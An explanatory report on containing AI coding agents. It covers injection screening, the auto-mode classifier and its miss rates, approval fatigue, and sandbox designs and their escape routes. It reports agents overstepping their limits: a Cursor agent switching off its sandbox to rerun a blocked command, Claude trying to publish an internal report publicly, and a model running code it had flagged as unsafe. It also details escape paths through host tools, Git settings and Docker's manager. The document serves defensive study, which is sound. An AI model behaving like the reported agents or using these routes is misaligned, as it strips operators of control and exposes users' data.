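If losing a million dollars would bankrupt the company in the example, its average loss of 209,800 dollars a year is a poor guide to what it should do. With ten hostile runs a year, it has an 82 per cent chance of no escape and a loss of 10,000 dollars, and an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape and a loss of a million or more.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. They defined risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, including an entry with its own probability for scenarios nobody has thought of. A list of the places hostile code may reach needs a similar entry, because an operator can forget a credential or a network connection.

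By this standard, prevention and a stronger sandbox are almost equal in the example. Halving either the hostile runs or the escapes leaves the company with roughly a 10 per cent chance each year of the million-dollar loss. To make an escape survivable, the company has to reduce the resulting loss, for instance by storing fewer records or keeping backups where the escaped code can't reach them.

Economists similarly distinguish self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* gives a firewall as an example of self-protection and a backup as an example of self-insurance. By these definitions, a sandbox is mostly self-protection, even though it looks like damage limitation, because it makes the large loss less likely without reducing its size.

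Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion* that people who dislike risk more will invest more in self-insurance, but not necessarily in self-protection. The standard model in Peter (2024), *The economics of self-protection*, helps explain why. Money spent on self-protection is gone whether or not the loss occurs, so in the worst case an owner bears both the full loss and the cost of the protection.

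### Attackers who adapt and retry

The example also assumed that every hostile run has the same 2 per cent chance of escaping. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts at those odds has an 87 per cent chance of escaping at least once. A real attacker may do better by learning from each failure.

Attempts can share a cause, just as layers can. The 2 per cent might be the chance that the one attacker behind all ten hostile runs knows a reliable way out of this sandbox. Then either all ten escape or none do. The expected loss is still 209,800 dollars, but it now combines a 1 in 50 chance of losing ten million with a 49 in 50 chance of losing 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point when they separate the first successful intrusion from later ones, since attackers may use a newly discovered hole intensively until someone closes it.

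They still defend using probabilities, because a probability describes the defender's uncertainty, even though the attacker may know exactly what will happen. Data can support such estimates for vandalism by large crowds, but hardly for a single attack by a hostile government. Even rough estimates can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions, as the formula does when every run is hostile.

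Measured failure rates are harder to rely on. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates, and Yang warns against treating its results as evidence of protection from one. Someone who knows the 174 rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rule gate missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set of cases its rules did not target.

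A defender can sometimes limit the number of attempts. OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after one forbidden request, and Chrome can stop a renderer that asks for another site's cookies. But attackers with a copy of the software can practise on their own machines, where the defender never sees the failures.

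## What can be prevented before an AI agent runs hostile code?

The operator of a coding agent can use controls at four points to try to keep hostile code from running: when the agent reads something, when the model decides how to respond, when the agent tries to run a command, and when a user opens a new project. Anthropic has published failure rates for most of these controls in Claude Code. Nearly all of these rates come from tests that Anthropic ran or paid for, and they measure quite different things.

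### Screening what the agent reads

A prompt injection can arrive in a web page, a file or the output of a tool. Even a trustworthy connection to GitHub, a website where developers share code, can deliver a file with hidden instructions, so checking the tool itself isn't enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore recommends screening tool results as strictly as web pages. It recommends doing this live, because once an injected instruction has made an agent send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

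Claude Code uses a probe, a program that scans each tool result before the model sees it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the probe finds suspicious text, it adds a warning to distrust the content and go back to what the user asked for, rather than deleting the text. The protection therefore depends on whether the model follows the warning.

In its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured how much the probe helps. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on but no probe, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. With the probe, those figures fell to 0.18 per cent and 4 scenarios.

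The successes were concentrated in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56 per cent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one. The average over all attempts therefore understates the danger in the scenarios that suit the attacker.

### Training the model to refuse injected instructions

During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for refusing injected instructions. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1 per cent of single attempts to make Claude Opus 4.7 follow such instructions succeeded on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The success rate rose to 5–6 per cent when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt between them.

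The lower figure fits an attacker who plants a malicious page and waits for an agent to read it, and the higher one fits an attacker who can practise. Practising can be easy, as Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM describe in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). They tested a commercial assistant that proposes fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. The assistant posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, so attackers could refine their text on their own projects before sending it to a target.

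Figures for newer models are not comparable with those for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic has retired the benchmark it used for that model, on which its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios from a red-teaming competition, in which participants had to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data. Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15. The figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

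Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks where it operated a graphical interface.

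A model can resist injected text and still obey a malicious user. In tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. No one promises complete resistance to injection either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

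### Reviewing commands with a classifier

If an injection gets past the probe and the model, a classifier can still stop the resulting command. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model for this. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. The classifier then examines only the flagged actions more slowly, using reasoning.

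The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't use explanations to win approval, and the injected text that misled it never reaches the classifier. After a block, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval decisions return to the user. This limits the number of attempts an attacker gets, though less strictly than OpenSSH's monitor does.

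In May 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions. An overeager agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of code when asked to clean up old ones. The figure therefore doesn't measure resistance to attackers. It is also based on only 52 real actions, mostly because such cases are rare and Anthropic had to collect them from its employees' sessions. About nine got through, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

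The classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The fast filter alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions in both sets but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

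A test that focused on this weakness produced a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios about routine jobs, such as deleting old files and restarting services, that varied in how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81 per cent. The classifier did not check some of the 253 actions, but it still missed 70 per cent of the dangerous ones it did check. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the gap between 17 and 81 per cent shows that a classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the actions in the test.

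Auto mode did far better against injections in a browser. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios. The probe and the classifier together cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 per cent without safeguards to 0.08 per cent, and against Opus 5 from 3.7 per cent to zero. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Hiding tool results from the classifier removes one shared cause of failure, but the test gives only the combined result, so it can't show how often both layers miss the same attack.

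Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and two other Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks had been tuned against the older Opus 4.7, and the models also resisted almost all of them without auto mode. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, designed attacks to defeat the classifier. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

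### Asking the user

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.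 Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught 6 that auto mode had missed.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and had less to lose from a careless click. The experiment also measures average attention rather than what a careful expert can do. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

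Even a careful reviewer cannot judge instructions they cannot see. The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested considered users to have consented to everything it did once they tagged a bug report for it. But Eykholt and colleagues could put instructions in a report that GitHub's normal display hid from people, while the assistant read them in the raw text. The assistant also had a list of permitted commands, but some had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used those features to run their own code on the company's servers.

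Users weaken their own approval rules by approving commands in advance. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules approve anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any program. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

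A sandbox can make permission prompts more useful by reducing their number. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox that restricted file changes and denied network access by default, the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent.

### Waiting until the user trusts a project

Some code can run before any of these controls take effect. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. Those settings could contain a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. If a developer downloaded a stranger's project and opened it just to review it, the stranger's code could therefore run before the developer answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this general kind.

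Each fix delayed reading or running the project's settings until the user had accepted the trust prompt. The fix belonged at this stage because the model had not yet proposed an action for the classifier or a permission prompt to review. The delay caused almost no inconvenience, since nobody needs a project's hooks to run before deciding whether to trust it. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat local settings like a request from the internet.

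This fix makes the trust prompt more important, and findings from October 2026 show how much can depend on it. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports on the browsers that five coding assistants use to preview projects and read web pages. Ordinary browsers stop a page from running commands on the computer or controlling what its address bar shows, and stop a local file from reading other files. The vendors had loosened these restrictions for their agents, and researchers at Forever Security got past one of the restrictions in each product.

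In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a malicious file in a project could read files elsewhere on the disk, including login keys, after the developer clicked a link the assistant offered. Codex had no check that limited the file's access to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop had one, but it did not cover background scripts. In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false address above a fake login form.

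A web page could get Cursor to run a command with the developer's full privileges after one careless approval. The sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack depended on the model and didn't work every time. Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October, while Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

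Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) described attacks on several AI browsers that leaked data between websites. The attacks closely resembled ones that web developers had spent years learning to stop.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about the local files because the user had already agreed to trust the project. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, replied that the trust prompt gives users no protection because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'."

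The vendors have a point, since a developer who trusts a project usually runs its code, and without a sandbox that code could read the same files. Weizman's claim about users is an impression, though a 97 per cent approval rate for permission prompts makes it plausible. But under the principle of least privilege, trusting a project to display a report is no reason to give that report access to login keys outside its folder. The trust prompt also still protects anyone who declines it, which it could not do when the settings ran before it appeared.

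### What imperfect prevention is worth

In the Shade coding test, the probe stopped about two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If each success led to hostile code, a sandbox behind the probe would face a third as many attempts, and the expected loss would fall by two thirds. That assumes the remaining attackers are no better than average at escaping, but someone skilled enough to beat the probe may also be more likely to know a flaw in the sandbox.

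Prevention also protects data that the agent is allowed to use. An email assistant's sandbox must let it read a mailbox and send messages, so an injected instruction could make it forward a private message. The model or a classifier can compare the action with what the user requested. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

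Some agents run without a sandbox, so stopping attacks before hostile code runs matters a great deal. When Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw in February 2026, its main session ran outside a sandbox by default and usually had all of the user's privileges.

### When the job is to run unreviewed code

The fix for the trust prompt worked because Claude Code could delay running a project's settings, but a coding agent can't wait for someone to read all the code it runs. Anthropic tells its classifier to examine the contents of a script the agent has written, not just the command that starts it. But auto mode also lets the agent install third-party packages that the project already lists. The install command looks the same whether a package is safe or hostile, and the package can contain thousands of lines that neither the user nor the classifier has read.

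Comparing an action with the user's request doesn't help if the request itself is the attack, as when an Anthropic employee pasted in a malicious prompt during a phishing exercise. It helps even less when customers are supposed to bring their own code. IBM's other test targeted a platform where customers could build agents and add tools written in Python. The testers asked an agent for code that would let an outsider control the container it ran in. The model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran the code anyway. The platform's tool builder could run a customer's code without using a model at all.

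The platform's developers imposed few restrictions because they meant it for experiments and expected customers to add safeguards before wider use. Refusing to run unreviewed code would have defeated the platform's purpose.

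## How do sandboxes limit what running code can do?

Suppose a coding agent installs a package on a developer's laptop. Code in the package then tries to read the developer's private key, a secret file that proves the developer's identity to servers, and to connect to an unfamiliar address, though the agent's task requires neither. Both actions need a system call, so a sandbox can stop them by controlling which component handles the call and what that component can access. In some designs the host's kernel handles it, and in others a separate kernel sits between the code and the host's kernel.

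### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest design runs the program on the ordinary system and has the host's kernel enforce extra rules on it. Seatbelt does this on a Mac. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process can use, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the files and the network. Many sandboxes for coding agents depend on the host's kernel in this way, as Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel*, a paper about a rival design.

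*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp. Before the agent's program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a list of the folders the program may read. The private key is not in any of them, so the kernel refuses the first request.

If the rules only list permitted ports, the kernel alone allows or blocks the second request. If they list permitted hosts, the kernel holds the call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the connection, so hostile code can't swap the address between the check and the connection. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name only once, at the start, so an attacker can't later point the name at a different machine.

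Sandlock can also split a task into linked processes with different rules. One process might read private data without a network connection, while the next has a connection but receives only what the first passes on. Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between them, so the developer still has to choose a sensible split.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with ten checks, including a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted host, and it followed its rules in all ten. None of the checks attacked the kernel, which they assume is sound. But a sandboxed program still makes many of its system calls directly to the kernel, and one flaw there could expose the whole laptop. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead for services where hostile customers share a machine.

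This design has no separate root account. The program runs under the developer's own account, and if it became root through a kernel flaw, it would be root on the laptop. A missing rule can also expose the host. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, used a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything it did not specifically forbid. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that this profile did not block system features that let the agent run code outside the sandbox. They work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring agents.

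Lists of forbidden shell commands can often be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Containers

In a container, the kernel looks for the private key among the container's own files and doesn't find it, unless someone has mounted the developer's folder (made it available inside the container). For the connection, the kernel uses the container's own view of the network and forwards the traffic. A separate view does not by itself limit where the traffic may go, so the operator needs an additional rule. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends refusing all connections at first and then permitting the necessary ones.

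The host's kernel allows or refuses requests from processes in a container, just as it does for a process restricted by extra rules. It also divides root's powers into separate permissions, called capabilities, and withholds some of them from root inside the container. But unless the operator maps the container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host, it is still the host's root account with fewer powers.

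*Aquifer* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can expose the host and, on a shared server, every customer's container. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi cites one in runc, a widely used program of this type, that let a specially made container reach the host's files until developers patched it.

*ClawLess* (2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker, the best-known container software, over ten years. Five had a severity score above 9 out of 10. The count doesn't show how many of the 37 hostile code could have used from inside a properly configured container.

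### A second kernel in front of the host's

gVisor, developed by Google, keeps the container but puts another kernel between it and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main parts. The Sentry is a program that imitates much of the Linux kernel without having a real kernel's privileges, and the Gofer handles access to files.

When the agent's program tries to read the private key, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, which serves the container's files and finds no key among them. The Sentry handles the connection with its own network software before passing the traffic to the host. Blocking a particular address requires a separate rule, as it does with an ordinary container.

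Code that becomes root in gVisor is root only within the system that the Sentry imitates. The first thing it can attack is the Sentry. If it takes over the Sentry, it can make only the limited set of host system calls that the Sentry needs, so an attacker will usually need a second flaw to take over the host. A single flaw can be enough if it is in the host's kernel and the Sentry's normal calls can trigger it. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes gVisor's isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because the host still handles some of the calls.

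gVisor also doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines how information can leak between containers, or between virtual machines, through the copies of shared files that the host keeps in memory. An attacker who learns something this way hasn't escaped, and the Sentry has nothing to block.

### Small virtual machines

A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Amazon uses software called Firecracker to run its customers' programs in microVMs. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines so that operators can keep using their usual container tools.

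When a program in a virtual machine tries to read a private key and open a network connection, the guest's kernel handles both requests. It can't find the key on the virtual disk because the host never put it there. It sends the connection's traffic to the monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine, through a virtual network card. The monitor can pass the traffic on only if the host has provided that card. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker that gives each job its own microVM and uses a direct channel between guest and host, so the guest has only the connections the host chooses to offer.

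Hostile code can attack the guest's kernel with any system call, but a successful attack gives it root access only in the guest. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the monitor, the emulated hardware, or the hypervisor. Firecracker and the usual Kata setup use KVM as the hypervisor, which is part of the host's Linux kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025) therefore object in *Goldilocks Isolation* that these designs still rely on the whole Linux kernel, and they cite attacks on both Firecracker and Kata that worked through operations forwarded to the host kernel.

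Moore and Zenla also examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that a separate guest kernel would have contained all of them. This is good evidence against sharing a kernel, but it doesn't show how often virtual machines fail, because Moore and Zenla deliberately left out flaws specific to other kinds of isolation. They both work for Edera, which makes a competing virtual machine system.

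Companies that host agents have mostly accepted the argument for separate kernels. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms give each agent its own microVM because one server runs agents for many customers. The microVM contains the agent's runtime, tools and files, while the language model runs elsewhere. The choice is less clear on a laptop with one user. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but says that how Seatbelt compares with a microVM depends on which attacks the user is worried about.

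### What isolation costs

Moore and Zenla measured Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker on one server, and Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on a workstation. The table shows their results and the path each request takes.

| Isolation | What decides | Root inside | Single failure that exposes the host | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | Host kernel, with a supervisor for some connections | No separate root | Kernel flaw or missing rule | About 5 ms added | Database speed unchanged; about 0.035 ms more per supervised network exchange |
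| Container (Docker) | Host kernel | Root on the shared kernel, with fewer powers | Kernel or runtime flaw, or an excess permission | 572 ms | Database at about 76% of normal speed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Sentry and Gofer, then host kernel | Root in the imitated system | Host kernel flaw that the Sentry's calls can trigger | 684 ms | Same processor speed as Docker; web server test took about 15 times as long |
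| MicroVM (Kata, Firecracker) | Guest kernel, then monitor | Root in the guest | Flaw in the monitor, imitation hardware or hypervisor | Kata 1,913 ms; Firecracker 2,422 ms | Processor speed same as Docker for Kata, half for Firecracker |

The start-up times in different rows aren't directly comparable. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock ran a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. Docker took more than twice that long on Moore and Zenla's server. Each team was also testing its own product against the others.

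The Firecracker figures need particular care. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds, but Moore and Zenla timed the whole startup of a container inside the virtual machine. They attribute Firecracker's poor processor speed to the container software they used with it, which did not make good use of the four virtual processors.

How much a sandbox slows down running code depends heavily on the work. Creating a new process was faster in both microVMs than in Docker, probably because the guest's kernel handles the request without involving the host. gVisor was slower than Docker at this because each call must pass through the Sentry. In a test that compiled the Linux kernel, Moore and Zenla's own system was 5 per cent slower than Docker but 59 per cent faster than gVisor and 52 per cent faster than Kata. Kata came close to Docker in their web server test,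 whereas *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata had the lowest web server throughput on computers with ARM processors.

Neighbouring programs can also affect a sandbox's speed. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory test beside up to seven other programs competing for memory. Docker's runtime and gVisor slowed down as the load increased, while Firecracker stayed steady because each guest allocated memory it had already obtained from the host.

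For many agents, the delays added by a sandbox such as gVisor are small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40 per cent slower, but the agents rarely had to wait for them. A coding agent that compiles large programs would be slowed more.

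Memory need not be a serious obstacle either. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak. Running 512 containers at once took about 5 per cent of the server's two terabytes of memory.

Preparing the software can take longer than starting the isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 17.4 seconds to ready a container that needed three large Python packages, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the part that held them. Operators can't always install everything in advance, because agents in 30.8 per cent of the 6,833 sessions the team studied imported new packages after their first step. Restoring a saved copy of a program's memory, with a package already loaded, took less than half a second. The team gives each request its own copy because sharing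 live memory between requests would weaken the isolation.

MicroVMs can also cost more to run on rented machines. Most cloud servers are already virtual machines, and Firecracker and Kata can run on one only if the provider exposes the necessary processor features. Otherwise, the user has to rent a whole physical machine. According to Moore and Zenla, prices for these started at more than 4 dollars an hour at Amazon, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine.

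Buyers can find reasonable figures for how fast sandboxes run but very few for how well they contain code. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on securing the execution of agents' code and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. The ranking of the four designs is based mainly on how much code an attacker can reach and on past flaws.

### How many people use a sandbox

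Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 (38.2 per cent) were running their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

The sample can't support a general estimate, because Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He suspects the true share is considerably lower. But the survey may undercount sandbox use, because 7 of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox explained that their agent's built-in one was sufficient. Counting them would raise the share to 33 of 68, or just under half.

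Of the 33 current and former users, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, 7 had trouble sharing files, and only 4 said that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Getting network connections to work was another common complaint. Among those who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Macs, in response to these complaints. It automatically shares the current folder with the guest, in both directions, and makes the guest's network services available on the laptop. It keeps Claude Code's login credentials outside the guest, behind a proxy. Sharing the folder and services is convenient but can reopen paths across the boundary. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service to the laptop. SideKernel has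 not had a formal security review.

### How configuration undoes isolation

An operator can remove much of a container's protection by misconfiguring it, even if the software has no flaws. Podala Narasimha describes the main mistakes for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The most direct routes from a compromised container to its host are excess privileges, shared views of the host's processes or network, and access to the host's files.

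Mounting the developer's home folder in a container makes the private key one of the container's files, so code inside can read it. A "privileged" container restores many of the powers that the kernel normally withholds from a container's root user, including control over the host's devices. Code that becomes root there may be able to take over the host without exploiting a kernel flaw.

A container that shares the host's network is no longer isolated from it, so it can contact services that accept connections only from the host itself. These services may not require a password, because their developers assumed that outside programs couldn't reach them. Rules that the operator attached to the container's own network may also stop applying.

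Access to the container manager is especially dangerous. Docker's manager usually runs as root and can start containers with access to the host's files, so a program that can command the manager can get it to do things that the program's own sandbox forbids. Cohen and colleagues found that sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, could reach Docker's manager, which ran outside their sandboxes and was not restricted by them. Pillar lists the problem as fixed.

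*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced a test called SandboxEscapeBench and found that capable models can exploit known classes of container weakness.

Kubernetes can reject some of these mistakes before a container starts. Its "restricted" security standard refuses privileged containers, shared host namespaces and direct mounts of the host's files. Podala Narasimha also recommends running generated code without root, with a read-only root filesystem and no capabilities, and withholding the credential Kubernetes can give a container to contact its control system. He combines these settings with gVisor or Kata, because correct permissions don't fix kernel flaws. His paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much protection each setting adds.

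### When host tools trust the sandbox's files

A coding agent must be able to change files in the project folder. Other programs on the laptop use the same folder, and many run outside the sandbox with the developer's full privileges. If one of them runs code or follows settings that the agent wrote, hostile code can escape without breaking the sandbox. It can then read the private key and open its connection, because the sandbox's rules no longer apply to it.

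Four of the seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 follow this pattern. One involved Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox. A Python project often contains its own interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and the extension started this interpreter to identify it. The sandbox let the agent change the interpreter, so the agent's code ran with the developer's privileges.

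In another case, Cursor took hooks from a settings file in the project and ran them outside the sandbox. A third case involved Git, the program that records changes to source code. Cursor's sandbox protected Git's settings folder only under its usual name, but Git also accepts other names. The agent wrote settings in a folder with a different name, and Cursor's Git extension read them and ran a command from them. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically, despite a protective setting called Secure Mode.

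Codex's list of safe commands allowed one Git command to run without approval because the command's name suggested that it only displayed information. The list did not account for the command's options or side effects. The GitHub assistant that IBM tested had a similar flaw.

Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their priority because they are difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. These conditions make an attack less likely, but developers routinely open other people's projects, and the evidence on permission prompts suggests that many will approve without looking closely.

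Stronger isolation doesn't protect the laptop when its tools open files that the agent has changed. SideKernel puts the agent behind a separate kernel, but the laptop's editor still opens the files that the agent changes in the shared folder. A hosted agent's working files stay in its microVM, which protects the laptop until the developer downloads the result and opens it with ordinary tools.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent and requiring approval when an agent creates or changes files that can start other programs. They also recommend recording which files came from the agent, much as Pillar's product does. Restricting the helpers is the most direct of these measures because it still works when nobody notices the dangerous file.

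Another way to delay the danger is to store the agent's changes in a separate layer, as Sandlock can, so the user can inspect them before adding them to the real folder or discarding them. Until the user adds them, the laptop's other tools use only the original files. This protects the laptop only if someone checks the changes properly, and a large update can contain far more text to check than a permission prompt.

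A coding agent's output can't be made harmless the way Chromium makes icons harmless, because the developer wants code that runs. The developer can still build and test the code inside the sandbox first, and can keep the editor from automatically starting anything in the project.

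## What still holds after an agent gains root inside its sandbox?

Code that gains root in a virtual machine's guest operating system controls nearly everything there. It can shut down monitoring programs, delete firewall rules, read every account's files and edit the logs. A control still holds only if something enforces it from a place that the code can't change.

Suppose an operator wants to keep an agent away from a certain network address. An agent with root in the guest can delete a rule that blocks the address in the guest's own firewall, but if the host drops the traffic after it leaves the guest, the agent's requests still won't arrive.

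Memory is protected in a similar way. The guest's kernel keeps a table of the memory each guest program may use, and root can take over that kernel and rewrite the table. But the hypervisor keeps a second table, which converts the guest's addresses into locations in the real machine's memory. The guest can't edit this table, and the processor applies it to every memory access the guest makes. The table confines a whole operating system in much the way Saltzer and Schroeder's register confined a single program in 1975.

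Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that a February 2026 security notice described a flaw in Kata Containers that let a container's user run code as root in the guest microVM. As far as anyone knew at the time, the flaw did not compromise the host or other containers.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, for office work rather than programming. Its typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that is always on instead of asking for approvals. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and files. The host shares only a workspace folder the user has selected and a folder called .claude.

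Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if an agent became root in the guest. These two appear to be the hypervisor boundary and vsock, which Anthropic says protect Cowork's mounted workspace.

The hypervisor limits the guest to the memory and virtual hardware the host has assigned it. Vsock connects the guest and host directly, without using the ordinary network. A root user in the guest can send any message through vsock, but the host decides which program reads the message and what that program does in response. As with OpenSSH's monitor, the protection depends on how carefully the receiving program checks each request.

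The other four mechanisms work inside the guest. Anthropic deliberately keeps them minimal because the outer layers provide most of the containment. The inner controls are still useful before code becomes root. For example, running code under an ordinary account can keep a faulty script from damaging the guest's system files. It also protects the hypervisor a little, since root can usually send commands to the virtual hardware that an ordinary account can't. But code that becomes root may be able to switch off all four inner controls, so the six mechanisms shouldn't be counted as six independent barriers.

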